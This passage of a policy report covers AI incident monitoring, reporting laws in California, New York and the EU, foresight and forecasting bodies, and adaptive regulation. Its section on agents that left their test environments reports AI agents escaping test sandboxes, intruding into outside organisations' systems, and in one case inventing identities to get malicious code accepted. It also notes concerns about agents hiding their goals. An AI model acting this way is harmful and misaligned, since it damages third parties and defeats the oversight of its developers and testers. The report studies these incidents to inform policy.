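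Incident counts based on news reports include only what journalists write about. A chatbot that gives a celebrity bad advice will probably make the news, but a hiring system that quietly rejects qualified applicants may never do so, because no applicant sees enough decisions to notice a pattern. Local stories in less widely spoken languages are also easy to miss. Trends are hard to interpret because more reports may mean more harm, more use of AI, or more reporters covering the subject. If incidents doubled while use tripled, the rate of harm would fall by a third, but the count alone would make AI look more dangerous.

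Counts of AI incidents based on press reports are better evidence of what kinds of harm occur than of how often they occur. Some of the most important events happen inside companies, so governments need other ways to learn about them.

### How information gets out of companies

Public transparency duties are the simplest form of monitoring. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Before a developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the report covers the model's intended uses, the results of risk assessments and whether outside evaluators took part. Anyone can read these documents, but companies write them and may redact trade secrets.

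A company may be more candid in a confidential report because its competitors cannot read it. Under California's SB 53, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that this suddenly makes an emergency agency important to the governance of frontier AI. But because the reports are confidential, the public cannot tell whether officials have understood them or acted on them.

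Whistleblowers can reveal what a company's report leaves out. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* explains that SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing AI risks if they raise safety concerns with regulators or inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that because the law's reporting duties are binding, an employee who reveals that a company has ignored them is reporting a breach of the law and is therefore protected. If the duties were voluntary, the same disclosure might show only that the company had broken a promise.

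In direct testing, a government or independent evaluator runs the model, so it does not have to rely on the company's account of what the model can do. The evaluator still needs either the company's permission or a legal power to get access before release.

### Incident reports in California, New York and the EU

Incident reports have the strictest deadlines, but how strict they are varies by jurisdiction. Counsel Stack reproduces the California provisions. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, and an article from the insurance publisher IRMI set out those of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show compliance with the binding AI Act.

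| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | AI Act duties since August 2025 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | 2 to 15 days from becoming aware, depending on the harm |
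| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |
| Risks from internal use | Summary every three months | Summary every three months | Part of risk assessment over the model's whole life |
| What the public sees | Frameworks, transparency reports and, from 2027, a yearly summary of incidents | Frameworks, transparency reports and, from 2028, a yearly summary of incidents | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed to manage risk |

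The EU's deadlines are for a first report, with more detail to follow. The shortest, two days, applies to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Signatories have five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A short deadline makes sense if officials can still contain the damage, but a company that has to report within 72 hours may not yet know what happened. Both American laws let it amend the report later.

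The definition of an incident matters more than the number of days allowed for reporting it. In New York, critical safety incidents include loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer can trigger a report, but only if its behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California's definition is very similar. Both laws mostly exclude near misses, although these often warn regulators of a danger with the least harm done.

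The penalties are also modest. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company at the revenue threshold, the maximum first fine is 0.2% of annual revenue. Reputation may be a stronger reason to comply, but incident reports are exempt from public records laws in both states, and the yearly summaries will be anonymous.

### The agents that left their test environments

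Incidents in 2026 show how these channels work in practice. On 21 July OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. The company reviewed about 141,000 transcripts, logs of what a model did during a test. On 30 July it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had entered the systems of three organisations.

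On 4 August, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, both disclosed more cases. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* that the institute had found 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI agents during its tests. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities to persuade a human to accept malicious code, according to Constantin (2026) in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*.

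Later in August, Anthropic found a fourth case of its own. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered outside systems in January, and nobody had noticed for about seven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the July search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found while gathering material to share with METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, though a Claude model reviewing other Claude models might share their blind spots.

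Stan (2026) noted in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that all four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but had left the connection open by mistake. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the three incidents it disclosed in July had done lasting harm.

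Mandatory incident reporting would probably not have revealed the Anthropic cases. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. Even the agent that invented identities in the UK tests deceived outsiders, not its developer, so the clause on deception does not clearly cover it. The EU Code's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches fits better, but it is less clear whether the Code's duties cover a model that is still being tested. A deadline that runs from discovery also could not have forced a report of the January incident before August. New York's "reasonable belief" standard makes it harder for a company to ignore evidence, but only evidence the company has seen.

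The other channels had similar limits. Anthropic could not have included the January incident in a transparency report when it released Opus 4.6, because the model was on the market by early March, months before the company knew about the incident. No employee knew about it either, so a whistleblower could not have revealed it. The victims were also an unreliable source. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that two of the first three organisations were unaware until Anthropic told them, while ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reports that none of them had detected the intrusion. Press monitoring could pick up the cases only after the companies had announced them.

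Outside scrutiny did better. Anthropic started looking because a competitor had disclosed its own incident, and found the January case because it was preparing to show its records to an evaluator. The UK institute reported the actions that took place in its own tests. Testing also created the danger, because the models ran without the usual safeguards so that testers could assess their capabilities.

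Regular searches of test records could have caught the January incident within days. A law could require developers to keep those records, search them on a fixed schedule, and report any unauthorised access to outside systems, whether or not it did harm. Such a rule would not catch everything, as Anthropic's incomplete first search shows. It would also produce many more reports, most of them minor, and someone would have to decide which deserve attention. Singer and colleagues list this sorting of incident information among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

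### False alarms and missed dangers

Even a good test can produce a lot of false alarms when dangerous models are rare. Suppose that developers release 20 frontier models a year, 2 of them dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. In an average year, the test will flag 1.8 dangerous models and 1.8 safe ones, so half of its alarms will be false even though it is right about 90% of models.

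A regulator could run a second, independent test of the same quality and act only if a model fails both. A safe model would fail both 1% of the time (10% of 10%), and a dangerous model 81% of the time (90% of 90%). Then 90% of alarms would be correct, but the share of dangerous models missed would rise from 10% to 19%. If the regulator instead acted when a model failed either test, it would miss almost no dangerous models, but most of its alarms would be false.

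| Average per year | One test | Both tests must agree | Either test is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught | 1.8 | 1.62 | 1.98 |
| Dangerous models missed | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| False alarms | 1.8 | 0.18 | 3.42 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 50% | 90% | 37% |

The best choice depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Compared with using a single test, requiring both tests to agree avoids 1.62 false alarms a year but misses an extra 0.18 dangerous models. Leaving aside the cost of testing, this is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous model is less than nine times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm delays a product by a month and a miss could cause a disaster, the regulator should act on the first alarm. It can also match its response to the strength of the evidence, for example by pausing a release for a few days after one alarm and taking stronger action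 if the second test confirms it.

These figures assume that the tests make their mistakes independently. If the second test made exactly the same mistakes as the first, half of the alarms would still be false. Two laboratories that use the same method may make nearly the same mistakes.

A regulator would also struggle to find out how good its test is. Even if it eventually learned which models had been dangerous, it would take five years to see ten at a rate of two a year. A test that catches 90% of dangerous models would catch nine of those ten on average, but a test that catches only 75% would still catch nine or more about a quarter of the time.

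## Foresight bodies: scientific panels, scenarios and forecasts

Even perfect monitoring would show a government only what AI systems can do today. To decide what to prepare for, the government also needs a view of what may come next. A foresight body is a group that assesses possible futures for decision-makers.

Foresight bodies differ in what they produce. A scientific panel reviews the research and reports what the evidence supports and where experts disagree. A scenario group describes several possible futures, usually without saying which is most likely. A forecasting panel gives probabilities for specific events, so anyone can later check how accurate its forecasts were.

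### Who appoints them and how they work

The International AI Safety Report is the best-known review of the evidence. It grew out of the AI summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023, and its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. Governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the independent experts who write the report decide its content. Because the report recommends no policies, governments that disagree about regulation can accept its findings more easily, but none of them has to accept or reject a specific proposal.

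The UN General Assembly established a similar panel of 40 experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. In September 2026 the panel released its first thematic brief, on the OpenAI models that had broken into Hugging Face, and summarised it in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they are doing. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either. The brief came out two months after OpenAI disclosed the incident, which is quick for a UN body.

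One scenario group is the OECD's expert group on AI futures. The OECD publication *AI's potential futures* summarises a report that lists ten benefits, ten risks and several policy priorities, such as clear rules on who is liable for harm. One of the risks is that governments will be unable to keep up. A ministry could use such a list to check that it has not forgotten a topic, but a list does not show how several risks might develop together. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, tried to show this in 2025 by writing five scenarios for advanced AI.

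The Forecasting Research Institute runs the largest regular survey of forecasts about AI, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). More than 330 experts take part, along with 60 superforecasters (people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. Participants do not have to agree, and the institute usually reports the median answer, which can hide wide variation. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts, so a minister who consults a single expert, however frank, will hear only part of the uncertainty.

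| Body | Who chooses the members | How it reaches a finding | How often it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The chair and organisers choose the writers; governments nominate advisers | Writers review published research | About once a year, with shorter updates |
| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's recommendations | Members review research and agree on a text | Once a year, with thematic briefs |
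| OECD expert group on AI futures | The OECD | Experts discuss and prioritise | As projects finish |
| Centre for Future Generations | The think tank itself | Authors write scenarios | As projects finish |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | The Forecasting Research Institute | Members forecast separately; the institute combines the answers | About once a month |

No government has a legal duty to respond to any of these bodies. Their findings are also less independent than they may appear, because Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the European Union's scientific panel. The same warning from all three should therefore not count as three separate confirmations.

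### The European Union's scientific panel

The EU's panel is unusual because its findings can start a regulator's procedure. Under the AI Act, the panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. It can do so if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or is capable enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules for systemic risk.

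The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the panel works. The Commission appoints up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms, after a public call for applications. They may not work for an AI provider, and they must publish their interests. With all 60 seats filled, an alert would go through these steps:

1. Members decide to prepare an alert. They do not need a request from the Commission.
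2. If they need information from a developer, the member leading the work can ask the AI Office to obtain it, with the support of at least 20 members.
3. The AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. It can refuse.
4. At least 31 members vote for the alert.
5. The AI Office receives the alert and decides whether to use its powers.

The majority rule protects companies from alerts that only a small faction supports. But if 25 of 60 independent experts suspected that a model was dangerous, the panel could not issue an alert, even though a regulator would surely want to know. Under the rules on information, the panel may also depend on the AI Office for the evidence that would persuade a majority, yet an alert is most valuable when the panel knows something that the AI Office does not.

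The AI Act's scientific panel started late, as the Commission announced the panel's members on 1 June 2026, ten months after the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*). According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, members held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, eleven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure.

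The scientific panel's members have had some influence since then. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that they contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. This is good evidence that the experts influenced a regulator's actions, though as advisers. The Commission's account mentions no qualified alert, and one would have added little because the companies had already disclosed the incidents.

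### A Delphi study from start to finish

Panels often need a way to collect opinions without letting the most senior or talkative members dominate. In a Delphi study, experts answer questionnaires anonymously over several rounds, and between rounds the organisers usually show them a summary of the group's answers so they can reconsider their own. A policy Delphi adapts the method to map disagreements on questions that have no single correct answer.

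In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used a policy Delphi to study the future of European AI governance. They tested their questions on a group of experts in Brussels in October 2023. The following April they invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Twenty-two responded to the first round and 19 to the second. Twelve of them took part in both, so the study had 29 respondents, about one in seven of those invited.

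The first questionnaire had 18 questions. Some described a possible development and asked how likely and how desirable it was, on a scale from 1 to 5. Others asked respondents to rank issues by importance. The second questionnaire had 12 questions and focused on specific policies. Respondents could explain their answers in both rounds.

The clearest result was a gap between what the experts wanted and what they expected. While 86% called robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade desirable, only 28% thought it likely. Another 10-year projection, that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up, was considered probable by 81% and desirable by nobody. The experts generally liked the idea of citizen participation, but it came last when they had to rank it against other priorities.

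In the second round, respondents rated ways to keep EU regulation up to date. Giving the AI Office and national authorities enough resources to enforce the rules scored highest, with an average of 4.4 out of 5. Regulatory sandboxes scored lowest, at 3.4, although the EU promotes them as a way to help rules adapt. Eighty percent of respondents disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on companies to regulate themselves.

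Only 18 people answered the question about keeping rules up to date, so one person's vote moved a percentage by more than five points. Few respondents came from business (two in the first round and one in the second), which may help to explain the hostility to self-regulation. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that it matters less for the finding on enforcement, because companies also want legal certainty.

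The study's measure of consensus is generous because it adds together the answers at two neighbouring points on the scale, including the neutral midpoint. For example, it reports a high consensus of 82% for "neutral to unlikely" on whether safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on larger models within a few years. Half of that 82% had chosen the midpoint, so the experts agreed less than "high consensus" suggests.

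The researchers also departed from the usual Delphi method. They did not give respondents the full first-round results or ask them to revise their answers, and they let new people join in the second round. This brought in a wider range of views, but the study cannot show whether experts would have changed their minds after reading one another's reasons. The chance to do so is the main advantage of a Delphi over an ordinary survey.

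The article's timing also limits its use to policymakers, since the experts answered in mid-2024 and it appeared in December 2025. By then, Ojanen and colleagues could report that, as the experts had expected, governments had not restricted large models over safety. That forecast now looks less secure, because six months later Anthropic disabled two of its most capable models in response to the US export order.

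### How forecasts of AI have turned out

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the progress that occurred an average probability of about 10%, and experts about 25%.

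The same people were too optimistic about hydrogen fuel and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. Individual forecasters could not beat a rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the rule either. An agency could reasonably start with a trend line, which takes almost no effort, and ask experts what might change the trend.

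The tournament also found no significant relationship between forecasters' short-term accuracy and how worried they were about existential risk. A government therefore cannot yet use these short-term records to settle its experts' disagreement about catastrophe.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports a survey conducted in April and May. The survey repeated a question from nine months earlier about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

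The survey also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% and 25% gives roughly a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039. This figure is more useful to a government than the 2050 median because institutions take years to build.

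Experts in the survey predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% reliability would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes, already close to that level. The median expert did not expect an 8-hour horizon until 2030. Reaching that from Mythos's level would take 1.4 doublings, or about nine months at METR's older estimate of one doubling every 196 days. The 2030 forecast makes sense only if progress slows sharply, to about one doubling every three years, though some experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown.

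Progress in mathematics was a bigger surprise. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems of which six were then unsolved. *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, published by the institute, reports that the median expert gave AI about a 20% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2030. In September 2026, OpenAI released an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Independent mathematicians checked the proof by computer within a day of its announcement, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

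The forecast is technically still open, because a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, recognises the solution, at least two years after publication. Some experts may therefore have been predicting the institute's procedures as much as AI's abilities. An official who wanted to know when AI would be capable of such work needed a question that didn't depend on the institute's recognition.

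The wording of a question can also mislead those who report the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report after a reader found such an error, according to the discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The survey had asked what share of the panel would later choose each description of AI progress, but the institute had treated the answers as the probability of each description coming true. These can differ, since someone who is 70% sure that the whole panel will choose "slow progress" would give 100%, not 70%, as the most likely share.

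In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd had already argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030. The comparison also covers a period of unusually fast progress, which makes bold forecasters look good, so company leaders may not always be the best guides. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output and employment, which is what a finance ministry would most want to know.

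AI may soon make forecasts much cheaper. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions, and that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. It is less clear how well AI handles the conditional questions that governments most need to answer when they choose a policy, such as whether requiring security tests would make a serious cyberattack less likely.

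A forecast can be inaccurate and still lead to the right decision. In the illustrative calculation earlier, building capacity was the cheapest policy for any probability of harm between about 3% and 37%. If a forecaster had said 10% when the true figure was 30%, the government would still have chosen that policy. A smaller error, saying 40%, would have led it to choose the strict rule, which becomes cheaper above about 37%. Officials can save effort by working out such thresholds first and then asking forecasters only which range the probability falls in.

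### Scenarios as tests of a plan

Scenario writers can reply that this record does not count against them, because a scenario can show whether a plan would work in the situation it describes, even if that situation never occurs.

Some state laws place extra duties on AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those duties apply in a scenario where a large company trains a dangerous model, but not in one where a firm with revenue of $50 million makes an equally dangerous model by modifying one that anyone can download. Legislators can learn of this gap without knowing how likely the second scenario is. They need a probability only when they decide whether closing the gap is worth the burden on small firms.

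This is a good defence of scenarios, but scenario writers still need some prediction to choose which few futures to write about. If they had relied on median views in 2024, they might have left out a world in which AI proves the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. A plan could work in every scenario and still fail because none of them matched what happened. It helps to include at least one scenario that most of the experts consider too fast, and one they consider too slow.

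Scenarios are also hard to learn from, because a scenario that doesn't state what is likely can't be proved wrong. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, is an exception because it gives dates and quantities. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts of the period. But it follows one course of events until it branches into two endings, and a government that prepared only for those would have taken the kind of gamble that scenarios are supposed to prevent.

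### What makes officials act on foresight

Fuerth's experience at the White House suggests that good forecasts can circulate for years without affecting decisions. The mildest remedy is to require the government to respond to them. Under Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, an independent committee reports to Parliament on progress every year, and the government has to publish a reply. A similar law for AI could require ministers to say which of a panel's findings they accept and what they will do about them. Ministers could still reply with empty assurances, but they could not ignore the report, and the panel could compare their promises with their actions in its next one.

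The EU pays members of its scientific panel for leading or contributing to tasks the AI Office requests. Members can also start an alert on their own initiative, but the rules do not provide the same payment for that work. This gives busy experts a reason to concentrate on what the regulator already wants to know. If the panel controlled a small budget, its members could more easily investigate dangers the regulator has overlooked.

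The strongest link between forecasts and rules is a trigger. A law could require a regulator to review its safety rules if, for example, the median expert put the chance of a major AI-enabled cyberattack within a year above 20%. But experts who knew this might adjust their answers to bring about the policy they preferred, and companies would have a reason to influence who sits on the panel. Events could also overtake a forecast before the next survey, as they almost did with the time-horizon forecast. It would usually be safer to tie the trigger to something a regulator can measure, such as a test result, and use forecasts beforehand to decide where to set it and how much time the response will need.

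## Rules designed to change

A trigger is one of several ways to change a rule without a new law. An adaptive rule includes a procedure for changing it as evidence comes in. The procedure specifies who will examine the evidence, when, and what they may alter.

Vague rules can also survive changes in technology, but their wording stays the same whatever researchers learn. SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid creating models with an unreasonable risk of severe harm. A court could have applied those words to a model nobody had imagined in 2024, but a developer might have found out what they required only by losing a lawsuit. Official discretion is faster but harder to predict, as Anthropic found when the Commerce Department restricted two of its models in June 2026. Adaptive rules also differ from deregulation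 because they can become stricter as well as looser.

### How rare planned adaptation has been

Researchers studied rules designed to change in other fields long before general-purpose AI. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) uses the term "planned adaptation" for policies that the government has committed in advance to re-examine from scratch, and for which it makes a systematic effort to gather new facts to inform that review.

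Researchers compiled a list of 32 US federal initiatives to revise existing rules, mostly on health, safety and the environment. Only five qualified as programmes that both studied the effects of rules and revised them. More than half of the 32 were excluded because the researchers could not confirm that the initiative had gone ahead, or because it dealt only with minor requirements. Six of those excluded were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Some of the remaining programmes changed rules without learning anything new about their effects, while others studied the effects but left the rules unchanged. The highway safety agency, for example, published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used them to adjust a rule.

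The search was informal, so five out of 32 is not an estimate for US regulation as a whole. But every president from Jimmy Carter to Bill Clinton told agencies to review their existing rules, and only one of those efforts produced a public account of what the agencies did.

The most developed of the five programmes sets limits on air pollution. Since 1977 the law has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its standards for six pollutants every five years. Research staff summarise the science, a committee of outside specialists checks the summary, and policy officials then consider whether to recommend a new standard. The EPA has often missed the deadline, and it started several reviews only after courts ordered it to. Even so, the reviews led it to tighten some standards and relax others.

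The EPA's reviews also changed what it measured. The standard for airborne particles at first covered all sizes, because the worry was visible black smoke. When studies linked smaller particles more strongly to disease, the EPA switched to those under 10 micrometres and later added a limit for those under 2.5. Congress paid for ten years of research timed to inform the reviews. McCray and colleagues cite estimates that particle controls account for about two-thirds of the measured benefits of all US regulation. AI regulators may need the same freedom to replace a measure that turns out to be the wrong one.

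Regulators revise aircraft safety rules in response to accidents rather than on a fixed schedule. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident and studies near misses, then sends recommendations to the authorities that write the rules. It has issued more than 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the authorities have adopted over 80% of them. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after a controversy over cargo doors that had failed in flight on DC-10s.

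In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who decide whether to change the rule. McCray and colleagues also found that no agency had enthusiastically promoted planned adaptation for its own rules. Officials worried about the cost of reopening old decisions and about looking weak if they reversed one. Companies are also reluctant to comply with a rule that may soon disappear. These motives probably explain many of the unkept promises, and an AI agency would face them too. The idea, at least, has spread to other technologies. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation Conference Report* (2018) describes a 2016 conference that discussed planned adaptation for autonomous cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine.

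### Devices for changing a rule

Under an if-then rule, legislators agree on a response before they know whether it will be needed, and it takes effect only when a stated condition is met. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes such rules for public bodies that use AI. Certain capabilities or patterns of incidents would automatically lead to stricter access controls, independent review or suspension. Xavier has not tested the proposal. When an if-then rule fails, the cause is typically its condition. A developer can avoid meeting a condition based on a test by not running the test, and officials may learn nothing from a condition based on an old benchmark once every new model gets full marks.

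A legislature can also write a duty into law and leave an agency to define who it applies to. Winter and Bullock favour this for terms such as "frontier model", because an agency can update its own definition faster than a legislature can pass a bill. But the agency may do nothing, or it may stretch the definition to cover companies the legislature never meant to include.

Scheduled reviews and sunset clauses both set a date for reconsidering a rule. A review obliges someone to examine the rule by that date, but it achieves little if the reviewer misses the deadline or nobody acts on the findings. A sunset clause ends the rule on that date unless the legislature renews it, so the rule's supporters have to make their case again, but legislators may renew it out of habit. For example, Congress gave several surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 an expiry date and made most of them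 permanent in 2006. A useful rule can also lapse because a legislature is deadlocked, and companies that expect this may delay spending on compliance.

Codes of practice supply detail that the law leaves out. The EU's AI Act imposes broad duties on developers of general-purpose models, and independent experts wrote a code that explains how to fulfil them, drawing on comments from companies and others. Revising the code is much easier than amending the Act. But companies can refuse to sign, as Meta did in July 2025, and the regulator then has to judge each of those companies' own way of complying with the Act.

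A management-based duty goes further and lets each company write its own detailed rules. For example, SB 53, the California law that succeeded SB 1047, requires large developers to set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, describe their safeguards, and follow what they have written. They must review this document every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A company can therefore respond to a new danger within days, but it can also weaken its safeguards just as quickly if it publishes its reasons, because the law sets no minimum standard for them.

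A regulatory sandbox, where a company tests a product with some rules waived, lets the regulator see how a rule works before applying it widely. But the companies that volunteer may be unusually careful, and a trial with a few hundred users reveals little about a model that millions will use. A sandbox also doesn't change any rule unless someone has a duty to act on the results. These limits may be why the experts surveyed by Ojanen and colleagues ranked sandboxes last among ways to keep EU rules up to date.

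### SB 1047 and DeepSeek

SB 1047 shows how one fixed number can limit an otherwise adaptive rule. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a new model fell under the bill if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the computing threshold every year, considering, among other things, how much computing power had gone into models already identified as dangerous. If the agency failed to act, the old threshold would have stayed in force. But the $100 million floor could have changed only with inflation.

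Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Three months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model, which performed nearly as well as the best models of the time. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training at $5.576 million, about an eighteenth of the bill's cost threshold, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at $2 an hour. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates that training took about 2.9 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirty-fourth of the bill's computing threshold. V3 became the base for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025.

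DeepSeek's figure covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and experiments, so it does not show that anyone with $6 million could have built the model. The figure is still close to what SB 1047 would have measured, because the bill also counted only the cost of the computing power used to train a model. Including the experiments would give a better idea of how many companies could build such a model, but it would not clearly have brought V3 under the bill.

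Winter and Bullock conclude that DeepSeek would have made the $100 million cutoff more or less obsolete within months. That is true if the cutoff was meant to cover every model near the frontier, but it would still have covered the most expensive models, which were usually the most capable. The main problem was that the agency could not have closed the gap. Even if it had lowered the computing threshold below V3's level, V3 would have been exempt because it cost too little.

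An earlier version of the bill had no floor, and Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added it to reassure start-ups that the law would never apply to them. Start-ups could rely on that only if an agency could not change the floor, so legislators had a reason to fix it in the law. They could have protected small companies differently, for example by exempting developers with low revenue, which would have left the agency free to cover a cheap but dangerous model from a large company.

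### What the European Commission can and cannot change

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Article 51 empowers the Commission to amend this threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, so *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) is wrong to criticise the Act for having no provision to update it. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object to an amendment, and can extend this by another three. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable.

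Reuel and Undheim's other, stronger criticism is that a threshold based on a single measure encourages developers to train models to just below it. The Commission's power to designate models individually reduces this incentive, but only if the AI Office knows enough about a model to spot the problem.

The Commission cannot change the Act's focus on models rather than the companies that make them. Winter and Bullock point out that this focus has already caused confusion, because it is often unclear when a modified model counts as a new one with its own obligations. In guidelines published in 2025, the Commission suggested that someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Guidelines can clarify the Act's definitions but not replace them, so if the main danger came from how a company combined several models,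 each below the threshold, the Commission would probably need a new law.

When the Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, the Act sorted AI systems by intended use. General-purpose models did not fit, so legislators had to add separate rules for them partway through the negotiations. Reuel and Undheim note that this was possible only because the law was still unfinished. If the models had become popular a few years later, the Commission could have amended many of the Act's lists and numbers, but it could not have filled the gap.

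### SB 53's review of its own definitions

Newsom wrote in his veto message that any framework for regulating AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", as quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, is in one respect harder to update than the bill he vetoed.

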